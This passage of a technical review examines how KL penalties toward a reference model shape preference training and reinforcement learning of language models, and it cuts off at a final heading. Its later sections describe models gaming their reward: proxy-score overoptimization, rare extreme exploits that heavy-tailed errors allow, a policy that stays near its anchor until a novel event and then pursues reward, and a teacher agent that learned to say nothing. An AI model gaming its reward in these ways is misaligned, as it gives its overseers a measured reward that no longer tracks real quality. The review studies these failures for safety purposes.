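HyPO relies on the preference data being right whenever they disagree with the anchor. Suppose a customer's data prefer compliance with harmful requests and the anchor is an aligned model that refuses 99% of the time. Then $\Delta_{\text{ref}} = \ln(0.01/0.99) = -4.6$, so HyPO ignores the anchor in the cases where it would have helped preserve refusals.

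An anchor can also lack a good behaviour. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* points out that a KL penalty discourages valid answers that the starting model rarely gives. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues that this is a particular danger with distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Distillation keeps common behaviours and tends to drop rare ones, and preference training anchored to the distilled model then penalizes relearning them.

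Cha and Cho first tested whether to distill a model before or after training it for reward, using points in a plane whose true distribution had eight clusters. A broad model had six clusters and a distilled one had three or four. Training the broad model towards a rewarded cluster and then distilling it earned more reward than distilling first, and the results varied less over 20 runs. Distilling after training also worked better with small SmolLM2 language models.

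The language-model test is weaker evidence about anchors than it looks. The broad model had 360 million parameters and the distilled one had 135 million, and each served as both starting point and anchor, so size or initialization may explain the result as much as the anchor does. The test also rewarded text to which the broad model already assigned high probability, so the target was not a rare behaviour.

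### How closely to follow the SFT model

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, examined the usual arrangement, in which the SFT model is both the starting point and the anchor. They trained SFT versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B (the latter called Tulu 2) on UltraFeedback. Their main measure was the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 804 instructions with its own. The table also shows how often each model gave the preferred answer in a pair the higher probability.

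| $\beta$ | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: correct ranking | Tulu 2: win rate | Tulu 2: correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best $\beta$ was 0.01 or 0.02, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used with these models. At 0.1, training left the anchor's wrong rankings largely uncorrected. But halving the best value made both models clearly worse, even as their rankings kept improving. With a weak penalty, the probabilities of a few tokens changed enormously. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell the most, so answers became longer.

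Liu and colleagues then asked whether DPO needs the anchor. They replaced the implied reward $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with $\beta\ln\pi$ and proved that this amounts to maximizing reward plus $\beta$ times the entropy of the answers. Entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so removing the anchor from DPO has the same effect as anchoring to a model that assigns every possible answer the same probability. With the best $\beta$ for each method, Mistral scored 16.3% with the anchor and 12.8% without it, and removing the anchor doubled the length of its answers. A third version, anchored to the SFT model's probability for the answer when the prompt is omitted, scored 13.6%.

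They also tried stronger anchors, keeping the same starting models. The table gives the win rate at the best $\beta$ for each combination.

| Starting model | Itself as anchor | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as anchor | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tulu 2 | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

Each model did best with the stronger anchor from its own family, and Liu and colleagues conclude that an anchor has to be compatible with the model being trained. With a compatible anchor, the best $\beta$ rose to 1. This makes sense because a large $\beta$ makes the model copy the anchor's relative preferences among answers, which is useful only if those preferences are better than the model's own.

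The case for stronger anchors is modest, however. The anchor Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scores 20.6% by itself, so a developer who wanted a good 7-billion-parameter model could have used it and skipped the training. Tulu 2's gain from the Llama anchor is 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with 804 prompts. The claim about compatibility rests on four combinations. When Liu and colleagues retrained the Mistral SFT model with its own DPO-trained version as the anchor, its score rose only from 16.2% to 16.8%. *Pre-DPO* (2025) also reports gains from an improved "guiding" anchor, without outside models or extra data.

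### Choosing among SFT checkpoints

Developers commonly keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from an SFT run, but *Select Before Use* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this checkpoint is often a poor choice for preference training. Validation loss measures how well the model imitates example answers, while preference training depends on telling better answers from worse ones.

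Suppose two checkpoints assign these probabilities to a good answer and a bad answer to the same prompt.

| Checkpoint | Good answer | Bad answer | Loss on the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.030 | 3.91 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.005 | 4.20 |

Checkpoint A has a slightly lower loss than checkpoint B, but it ranks the bad answer above the good one. Checkpoint B is a better starting point for DPO because it ranks them correctly, so DPO doesn't have to overcome a wrong preference in the anchor.

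Li and colleagues propose RewardRank, a selection rule that estimates, without any training, how well each checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective. On the recipe for Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral 7B, the checkpoint it selected raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% in relative terms, which would take a 10% win rate to 16.8%. The chosen checkpoint is both the starting point and the anchor, so we can't tell from this gain how much a better anchor alone would help.

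*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also supports the warning about validation loss. It reviews cases in which validation loss and the quality of generated text diverged, and notes that some researchers select checkpoints by reward-model scores or by the generated answers.

Even testing how checkpoints behave may not be enough to choose between them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) made six versions of a model that differed only in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining, at most 1% of what came before. After identical SFT, they scored within about a point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general ability. The same further training, whether DPO or reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, then produced very different results. A developer choosing between similar checkpoints may therefore have to run a short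 trial of the next stage with each.

### Preference training without an anchor

Some preference methods leave the anchor out and limit change by other means. SimPO uses the average log probability per token as its implied reward:

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln\pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln\pi(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a target margin. As the preferred answer's lead grows past that margin, the loss flattens and learning slows. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that SimPO depends on $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to control drift from the starting model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes ORPO's loss as the ordinary SFT loss on preferred answers plus a term that raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The SFT term keeps the model close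 to those preferred answers rather than to an earlier model.

These methods save the memory and computation that a second model requires, but comparisons of their quality conflict. On the main test in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), SimPO was the worst method at 3 billion parameters, scoring 6.9% to DPO's 14.4%, and the best at 7 billion, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. The two models scored about 11% and 76% before this training, so size may not be the only reason the ranking changed. Tuning also affects the ranking. ORPO had outperformed Zephyr, which used DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, but Liu and colleagues' DPO model at $\beta = 0.01$ scored 16.3% to ORPO's 14.7%.

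*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety of ORPO with that of three methods that use an anchor, including PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The models were trained on a mixture of general and safety data, starting from a LLaMA-7B SFT model with no safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered instead of refusing. The first column of results is for requests like those in training, and the other two are for unfamiliar sets.

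| Method | Anchor | Similar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before training | – | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | SFT model | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | SFT model | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | SFT model | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | None | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

ORPO generalised worst, but probably not mainly because it lacks an anchor. The SFT model answered 91.4% of the DataAdvisor requests, so staying close to it could not have taught DPO or PPO to refuse them. KTO also did poorly, even though it has an anchor. Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term caused its poor generalisation. The results show that strong preference data can overcome an unsafe anchor.

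The SFT anchor may have helped in a different way, by limiting needless refusals, which rose steeply when Janiak and colleagues let PPO drift more than 6 nats from it. ORPO kept more variety than the other methods on one measure, sentence-embedding similarity, but differences in overall variety were small.

### Mixtures of anchors

A developer who wants a base model's variety and an aligned model's refusals might penalize distance from both. With reverse KL, a weighted sum of the two penalties is equivalent to penalizing distance from a single anchor, a geometric average of the two models like the one Gan and Zhu sample from. In the refusal example, an anchor that weights the base and aligned models equally refuses 70% of the time. Giving the aligned model 90% of the weight raises this to 97.9%, but the anchor still complies 2.1% of the time, about twice the aligned model's rate of 1%. The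 anchor is a compromise between the two models on every prompt, including prompts where one of them is worse.

In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) tested mixtures of seven chat models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, as anchors for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They measured how often the trained model gave the preferred answer a higher average probability per token than the rejected one. On a set of safety comparisons, six of the seven models beat every mixture when used alone as the DPO anchor. On UltraFeedback, one mixture did slightly better than the single anchors, and the rest again lost to six of the seven. Some mixtures failed to train on UltraFeedback because of numerical instability.

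The choice of weights was part of the problem. An earlier method, MRPO, gives more weight to models that more strongly favour one answer in a pair over the other, even if they favour the wrong one. When Wu and Echarghaoui based the weights on this kind of confidence, most of the weight went to Phi-3-Medium, the most overconfident model and the worst single anchor. Weighting the models by accuracy worked better.

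Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that an anchor mainly keeps text coherent and that it matters little which model is used. But Liu and colleagues found that changing the anchor raised Mistral's win rate from 15.4% to 20.3%. The results may differ because Wu and Echarghaoui measured how well models rank two given answers, while win rate measures the quality of the answers models write. Wu and Echarghaoui also did not fully tune $\beta$, used only 5,000 training pairs, and chose anchors with mostly similar accuracy.

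None of their mixtures paired a base model with its aligned version. For that pair, a developer could avoid the compromise by using each model as the anchor only on inputs where its behaviour is worth keeping, such as the aligned model on harmful requests and the base model on the openings of stories.

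## Should the anchor stay fixed, move, or be dropped?

The anchors compared so far stay fixed throughout training. In a long reinforcement learning run, the model may move far from its starting point, and a penalty for doing so then limits improvement as well as damage. Some developers therefore update the anchor during training, and others train without one. Both groups usually still limit how fast the model changes, which is easy to mistake for a limit on how far it can move from its starting point.

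### A limit on each step is not a limit on the total

PPO and GRPO write a batch of answers with the current model and then often take several gradient steps on that batch. As the weights change, the batch becomes a worse sample of what the model would now write, so both algorithms limit how far one batch can move the model. For each token they compute the ratio $\rho$ of its current probability to its probability under the model that wrote the batch, and they maximize

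$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

Here $A$, the advantage, is positive for answers that earned more reward than expected, and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective further, so that token's gradient drops to zero. Updates from other tokens can still raise its probability, because they change the same weights.

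Clipping's allowance for change starts again with each batch, because the updated model writes the next one. If training raises a probability by 20% per batch, an answer that began at 1 in 1,000 passes 50% after 35 batches. A KL penalty towards a fixed anchor compares the model with its starting point, which clipping never does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that the original form of GRPO uses both.

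The names add to the confusion because a KL penalty can also limit each step. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains small models from scratch with GRPO and penalizes divergence from the model that wrote the current batch. Without this penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end of an answer, and errors rose during training. That result supports limiting each step, but it doesn't show whether a trained model should stay near an earlier one.

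### Anchors that follow the model

The simplest moving anchor is a *reference reset*, which replaces the anchor with a copy of the current model. NVIDIA researchers made the technique well known in 2025 with ProRL. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by an overlapping team, applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. The team found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and slow learning, so they reset the anchor when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

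It is odd that the KL term could dominate when $\beta$ was only 0.0001. One possible cause is the way GRPO estimates KL. If the model samples a token that it gives a probability of one in a million and the anchor gives 50%, the estimate for that token is about 500,000, or 50 after multiplying by $\beta$. A batch could hold over 30 million tokens, so some tokens this unlikely would be sampled.

The training took eight consecutive runs. Coding scores fell sharply when the team extended the first run, but after a reset the second run continued to improve with the same settings. Each reset replaced the anchor but also cleared the optimiser's running averages, and later resets often came with other changes, such as new data or more answers per prompt. The report therefore shows that the whole procedure worked, but not how much the new anchor contributed.

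Other developers reset the anchor on a schedule. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter reasoning, but a model that changes too quickly under this reward can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The method replaces the anchor with a copy of the current model after a fixed number of training steps, and repeats this throughout training, so the model can shorten its answers gradually.

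Trust-region DPO applies the idea to preference training, either by copying the current model into the anchor at intervals or by gradually blending its weights in. A reset helps DPO correct an anchor's wrong rankings. In the earlier example of a pessimistic pair, learning had slowed to a factor of 0.12 while the model still preferred the rejected answer. Resetting the anchor at that point restores the factor to 0.5. But a reset also restores the factor for pairs the model already ranks correctly, so the gap between the two answers' probabilities keeps growing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on summarization with four models. Trust-region DPO changed the win rate by between −1.4 and +1.8 points relative to ordinary DPO.

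WARP, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, used a running average of the model's recent weights as the anchor. If each step moves the anchor 1% of the way towards the current model, and the model moves steadily, the anchor trails about 100 steps behind. The penalty then depends on how fast the model is moving, not on how far it has moved from the start. WARP limited the total distance in a separate stage, by averaging the trained weights with the starting weights.

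### How the rounds add up

Call the training between two resets a round, and suppose that each round reaches its best policy. The first round ends at $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the original anchor. The second starts from there and multiplies by the same factor again. After $i$ rounds,

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{i-1}\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{i r/\beta} = \pi_0\,e^{r/(\beta/i)}$$

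Ackermann and colleagues show that this is the best policy for a single round with the original anchor and a penalty of strength $\beta/i$. In the running example, the anchor gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, A has reward 0 and B has reward 1, and $\beta = 1$.

| Rounds | Probability of B | Reverse KL from the previous anchor | Reverse KL from the original anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
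| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

No round moves the model by more than 0.12 nats, yet after five rounds it is nearly 2 nats from the original. A developer who tracks only the KL from the current anchor would see small values that eventually shrink. Logging the KL from the original model as well would show the total drift.

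Resetting the anchor makes rare harmful acts much harder to contain. In the earlier file-deletion example, a slight reward advantage made deletions a hundred times as common, raising them to 1 in 100 tasks. With a fixed anchor, they stay at that rate. With a reset, the second round multiplies the odds by a hundred again, and the agent deletes files in about half of all tasks.

Answers with equal rewards keep their original relative odds through any number of ideal rounds. Real training also changes behaviour by accident, and the two kinds of anchor affect those changes differently. Suppose the refusal rate on some prompts slips from 99% to 90%, although the reward doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. A fixed anchor keeps pulling the rate back towards 99%, while resetting the anchor makes 90% the new target.

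### Why not just use a weaker penalty?

Lowering $\beta$ leads to the same best policy as a series of resets, so any advantage of resets must come from the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues found that no fixed $\beta$ matched resets on a summarization task. They attribute this to effects on the reward model's accuracy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a different reason, which applies even when the reward is perfect.

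Their starting point is that the gradient of expected reward can make the best answer rarer. Suppose a model gives the best answer, with reward 1, 10% of the time and a decent answer, with reward 0.8, 60% of the time. The other 30% is spread over thousands of answers with reward 0, so the average reward is 0.58. If each answer has one adjustable score, the gradient changes that score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The decent answer's score rises by 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132, but the best answer's rises by only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042. That is less than the probability-weighted average increase of 0.083, so the best answer's probability falls.

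A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this first step, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the start. The best policy under the penalty would make the best answer more common, at 14% for $\beta = 1$, but training initially moves away from that policy.

Huang and colleagues prove that this can become extreme. In their example, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but ordinary policy-gradient training drives that probability almost to zero before it recovers. The number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A fixed anchor does not help at any strength, because a penalty weak enough to allow a reward that close to the maximum pulls the model back strongly only once the probability of the best answer is already close to zero.

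With resets, each round can use a strong penalty, because later rounds can continue the improvement. If every round comes close enough to its target, then on most prompts the model keeps giving the best answers at least half as often as it did at the start. In the ideal case, the shortfall in reward after $t$ rounds is at most $\beta \ln C / t$, where $C$ is the average number of tries the starting model needs to produce a best answer. With $C = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, the shortfall is under 0.05 after 36 rounds.

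The full guarantee covers only a simplified model that learns weights on fixed features and produces each answer as a single unit. It also requires solving each round accurately, but Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take just one to four gradient steps per batch. "Best" here means best according to the reward, so the theorem does not protect good behaviour that the reward leaves out.

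### Penalizing distance from both models

A paper from February 2026 puts the limit on each step and the limit on the total into one objective. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that clipping and a fixed KL penalty together confine the model to the overlap of two regions, one around the latest policy and one around the starting model. This overlap shrinks as training moves the model away from its start. They propose to maximize

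$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(y)] - \beta\left(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi_t$ is the latest policy and $\alpha$ sets the balance. As with any weighted sum of reverse KL penalties, this is equivalent to a single anchor, the geometric average $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. The anchor follows the model but never lets go of the starting point.

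The reset formula shows how much of a total limit remains. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-odds of answer B over answer A after $t$ rounds, and $\Delta r$ the difference between their rewards. Each ideal round gives

$$\ell_{t+1} = \alpha\,\ell_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_t + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

This settles at $\ell_0 + \Delta r/(\alpha\beta)$, the best policy for a fixed anchor with a penalty of strength $\alpha\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, B's probability rises from 10% to 23%, 33% and 39%, then levels off at 45%. At $\alpha = 0.1$, which He and colleagues used in some tests, the limit on total change is only a tenth as strong as with a fixed anchor and a penalty of strength $\beta$. At $\alpha = 0$, the method resets the anchor every round and no longer limits the total change.

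They first added the second penalty to PPO and trained a model to be helpful. A judge preferred its answers to the starting model's 80.9% of the time with standard PPO, 88.4% with both penalties and no clipping, and 90.4% with both penalties and clipping.

Their main method, *dual-regularized advantage regression* (DAR), replaces reinforcement learning with weighted supervised fine-tuning. The current model writes several answers to each prompt and then trains on them, with each answer weighted by

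$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A(y)/\beta}$$

DAR gives an answer more weight if it earned a high reward and less if it has become much more likely than it was at the start. With Qwen2-7B as the starting model, DAR's answers beat that model's 98% of the time on summaries and 93% on helpfulness, compared with 83% and 87% for GRPO. On harmlessness, both methods scored 86%.

Part of the improvement comes from the supervised loss. When He and colleagues optimised the same objective with ordinary policy gradients, the reward collapsed during training. Their charts of reward against KL also favour DAR, because they show its distance from the mixed anchor, which is closer to the trained model than the starting model is.

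The tests of $\alpha$, the weight on the starting model, are the most informative about fixed anchors. In this setting, weakening the anchor by lowering $\alpha$ improved performance and made answers longer. Removing the anchor altogether made answers needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked the token that ends an answer.

### What published recipes do

Several recent recipes for training reasoning models and agents do not penalize the model for moving away from a fixed anchor. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes its reasoning stage as GRPO without the KL term. *GLM-5* (2026), on the next generation, says the term was left out "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Ackermann and colleagues, the Allen Institute for AI also dropped the term for Olmo. Lambert reports that the team behind TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a command-line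 terminal, tried a small KL penalty. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets $\beta$ to zero.

Accounts of Moonshot AI's Kimi models appear to conflict. Ackermann and colleagues list Kimi among the projects that kept the KL term for stability, while Lambert writes that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. The loss that Huang and colleagues give for Kimi K1.5 and K2 explains at least part of the disagreement. Written with $\beta$, it is

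$$\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \left(r(y) - \bar r\right)\right)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for the prompt. The log ratio keeps the new policy close to $\pi_t$, as a KL penalty would. But $\pi_t$ is the latest policy, so the loss limits each step and leaves the total free. Kimi therefore kept a form of regularization, but without a fixed anchor.

| Recipe | Penalty towards an earlier model | Reason reported |
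|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | None in reasoning training; a later stage imitates earlier checkpoints | Faster improvement, then recovery of lost skills |
| Olmo | None | The penalty slows training and may not help |
| TMax | None | A small penalty lowered the reward |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | Latest policy only | Stability |
| NVIDIA's 1.5B model | Very weak, with resets | Stability and variety, without stalling |
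| Aryabhata 2 | None | Too little memory for a second model |

Compute and memory limits explain some of these choices. The anchor needs no training, but it still has to process every answer in full, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes can take a lot of compute at scale. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for a model that solves science and mathematics problems, dropped the anchor because its two processors did not have enough memory to hold two models.

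There are also technical arguments for dropping the penalty. Lambert points out that rewards based on checking an answer are harder to game than a learned reward model, so the penalty is less necessary. On-policy training also tends to keep the model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. In a run with OLMo-2-7B at $\beta = 0$, the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. *Scaling Up RL* objects that the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to base models, which have to change a lot before they can reason at length. Its own starting model already reasoned coherently, and even a very weak penalty helped keep that model's answers varied.

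Lambert argues that the more urgent problem for agents is a mismatch within each step. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the weights can change during that time. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In TMax, instability grew once tasks passed 10 turns and was absent below 5. To limit the mismatch, GLM-5 ignores any token whose probabilities in the two programs differ by more than a factor of two. Such filters keep training stable but do not pull the model back towards earlier behaviour.

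GLM-5 nevertheless returns to earlier models at the end. Its report acknowledges that training for one goal after another can gradually erode earlier skills. In the final stage the model writes answers to prompts from the earlier stages, and the checkpoint that finished each stage acts as a teacher for that stage's prompts. The advantage of each token is

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(t)}{\pi(t)}$$

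GLM-5 removes the KL term while the model is learning to reason. It later uses the same divergence to recover lost skills, minimizing reverse KL from a teacher token by token on the model's own answers. Each set of prompts has its own teacher as the anchor. This avoids slowing the reasoning stage, but it can recover only skills for which the developer has kept both a checkpoint and suitable prompts.

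### Refusals, honesty and readable reasoning

The experiments on resets and on DAR measure rewards, win rates and task accuracy, but not whether a model that was already safe keeps refusing harmful requests or stays honest. The harmlessness test by He and colleagues comes closest, but its reward favoured harmless answers, so it shows how well the model learned harmlessness rather than whether a model stays harmless when trained for something else.

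Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of Chen and colleagues' runs, but they counted their two safety tests only as part of an average, and the runs were short compared with NVIDIA's. Janiak and colleagues saw needless refusals when PPO moved the model far from its SFT anchor, which gives some reason to limit the total distance even when the reward favours safety.

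Resetting the anchor could erode refusals, according to a simple calculation, but experiments have not yet confirmed or refuted this. Suppose an aligned model refuses 99% of harmful requests and the reward slightly favours compliance, by half of $\beta$. With a fixed anchor, the best policy still refuses 98.4% of them. With resets, it refuses 40% after ten rounds. This applies only if training includes such requests.

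Developers have paid more attention to the readability of reasoning, though mostly by fixing problems after they appear. *GLM-4.5* describes a last round of training to reduce mixed languages, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes. Each often affects under 1% of outputs, so the developers collected prompts that were especially likely to trigger them. The report includes no test of whether a KL term would have prevented these faults. NVIDIA's model was trained with a KL term and still began to repeat itself without stopping during its third run. The team corrected this by penalizing answers that did not end properly.

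## Does an anchor stop a model from gaming its reward?

Besides preserving old behaviour, an anchor can help keep the reward trustworthy. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between the SFT model's answers, so it predicts people's preferences fairly well only for answers similar to those. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers, which may be unlike any that people compared. A developer could collect new comparisons as the model changes, but Ackermann and colleagues note that this can be costly. A KL penalty towards the SFT model is a cheaper substitute, meant to keep the model's answers similar to those the reward model can score accurately.

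### The true score rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens outside that region. Asking people to judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. Its "gold" scores decided 100,000 comparisons, and smaller proxy reward models learned from those. Gao and colleagues then trained GPT-3 models to raise the proxy score. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

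$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. According to this formula, the whole gain is gone by the time the KL reaches 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores.

Adding a KL penalty made the model settle at a smaller distance, but its gold score at any given distance was the same as without the penalty, so stopping training early would have done as well. The penalized runs had higher proxy scores at a given distance, so the gap between the measured reward and the true one was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

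A developer also can't assume that a KL value that is safe for one method is safe for another. Picking the best of 1,000 sampled answers moves the output distribution by only 5.9 nats, and reinforcement learning needs far more KL for a similar improvement.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the true score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and derived a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data and explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The finding about the penalty has held in at least one newer setting. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to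 maximise its scores from a judge model that did not reason before scoring. The trained models gamed the judge to a similar degree with $\beta$ anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

### Very large errors in the reward

How much a model can game its reward at a small KL depends on how often the reward is wrong by a huge amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the measured reward as the true value plus an error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

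Suppose that under the anchor, the reward's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ (a heavy tail) or $e^{-t}$ (a light tail). A trained model gives answers with errors above $t$ a fraction $10/t$ of the time and otherwise behaves like the anchor. Its average reward rises by about 10 or more, although its answers are no better.

| $t$ | Share of answers with errors above $t$ | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
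|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.0024 | 10 million |

With a light tail, the false gain always takes about 10 nats, but with a heavy tail, the model can get it with almost no KL divergence by gaming the reward more rarely and more extremely. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the anchor, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

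The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but training may not find them. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, rules out this failure. But a capped reward would also hide rare, enormous losses, which an agent that trades stocks needs to account for.

Existing reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models and 16,000 chat-model outputs with one of them. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal. A search for high-scoring gibberish also found little to exploit. A chat model that produced the search's best sequence 1% of the time would be over 13 nats from its anchor but gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

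Light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward model's errors were not independent of the true value. Suppose a reward model makes large errors only on mediocre answers. Mediocre answers then get the highest scores, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. In that case, staying close to the anchor helps only up to a point, and the theory doesn't specify that point.

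### An imitator cannot rule out what it has never seen

Developers want the model to avoid things that trusted people would never do, but the anchor only imitates people and may sometimes do those things. Suppose people never take some action and the anchor takes it once in 1,000 times. The KL from people to the anchor is only 0.001 nats, so the anchor is an excellent imitation by that measure. A trained model that copies the anchor exactly has a KL of zero from the anchor but an infinite KL from people, because it still takes that action 0.1% of the time.

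Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this gap can be serious in unfamiliar situations. Their anchor is an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the past, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. If specifying this change takes 20 bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least $2^{-20}$ of the first one's weight, or about one millionth. Past data can't lower this ratio, because both hypotheses predicted the data equally well. A model that waits for the event and then pursues reward therefore adds at most $20\ln 2 \approx 13.9$ nats to its divergence from the anchor, however long it continues.

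More data about people would help only by making simple new events rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that has not happened yet.

They looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The untuned Mixtral served as both the student and the anchor. A fixed penalty either failed to restrain the agent or prevented it from learning, so they built a hard limit on the total KL into the agent's network. With a limit of 20 nats for the conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. After those, the anchor predicted more silence, so the agent could stay silent while adding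 almost no KL. GPT-3.5 judged the untuned model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with an agent limited to 10 nats.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total KL over an episode, because a single switch to bad behaviour barely changes the per-token average. They acknowledge that no real network is an ideal Bayesian predictor, and that the experiment doesn't confirm one step of the argument, that reward-maximizing strategies are simple because they maximize reward. They propose an anchor that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, a model that stays close to this anchor stays at least as close to the trusted people. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build one.

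### What chi-squared can guarantee

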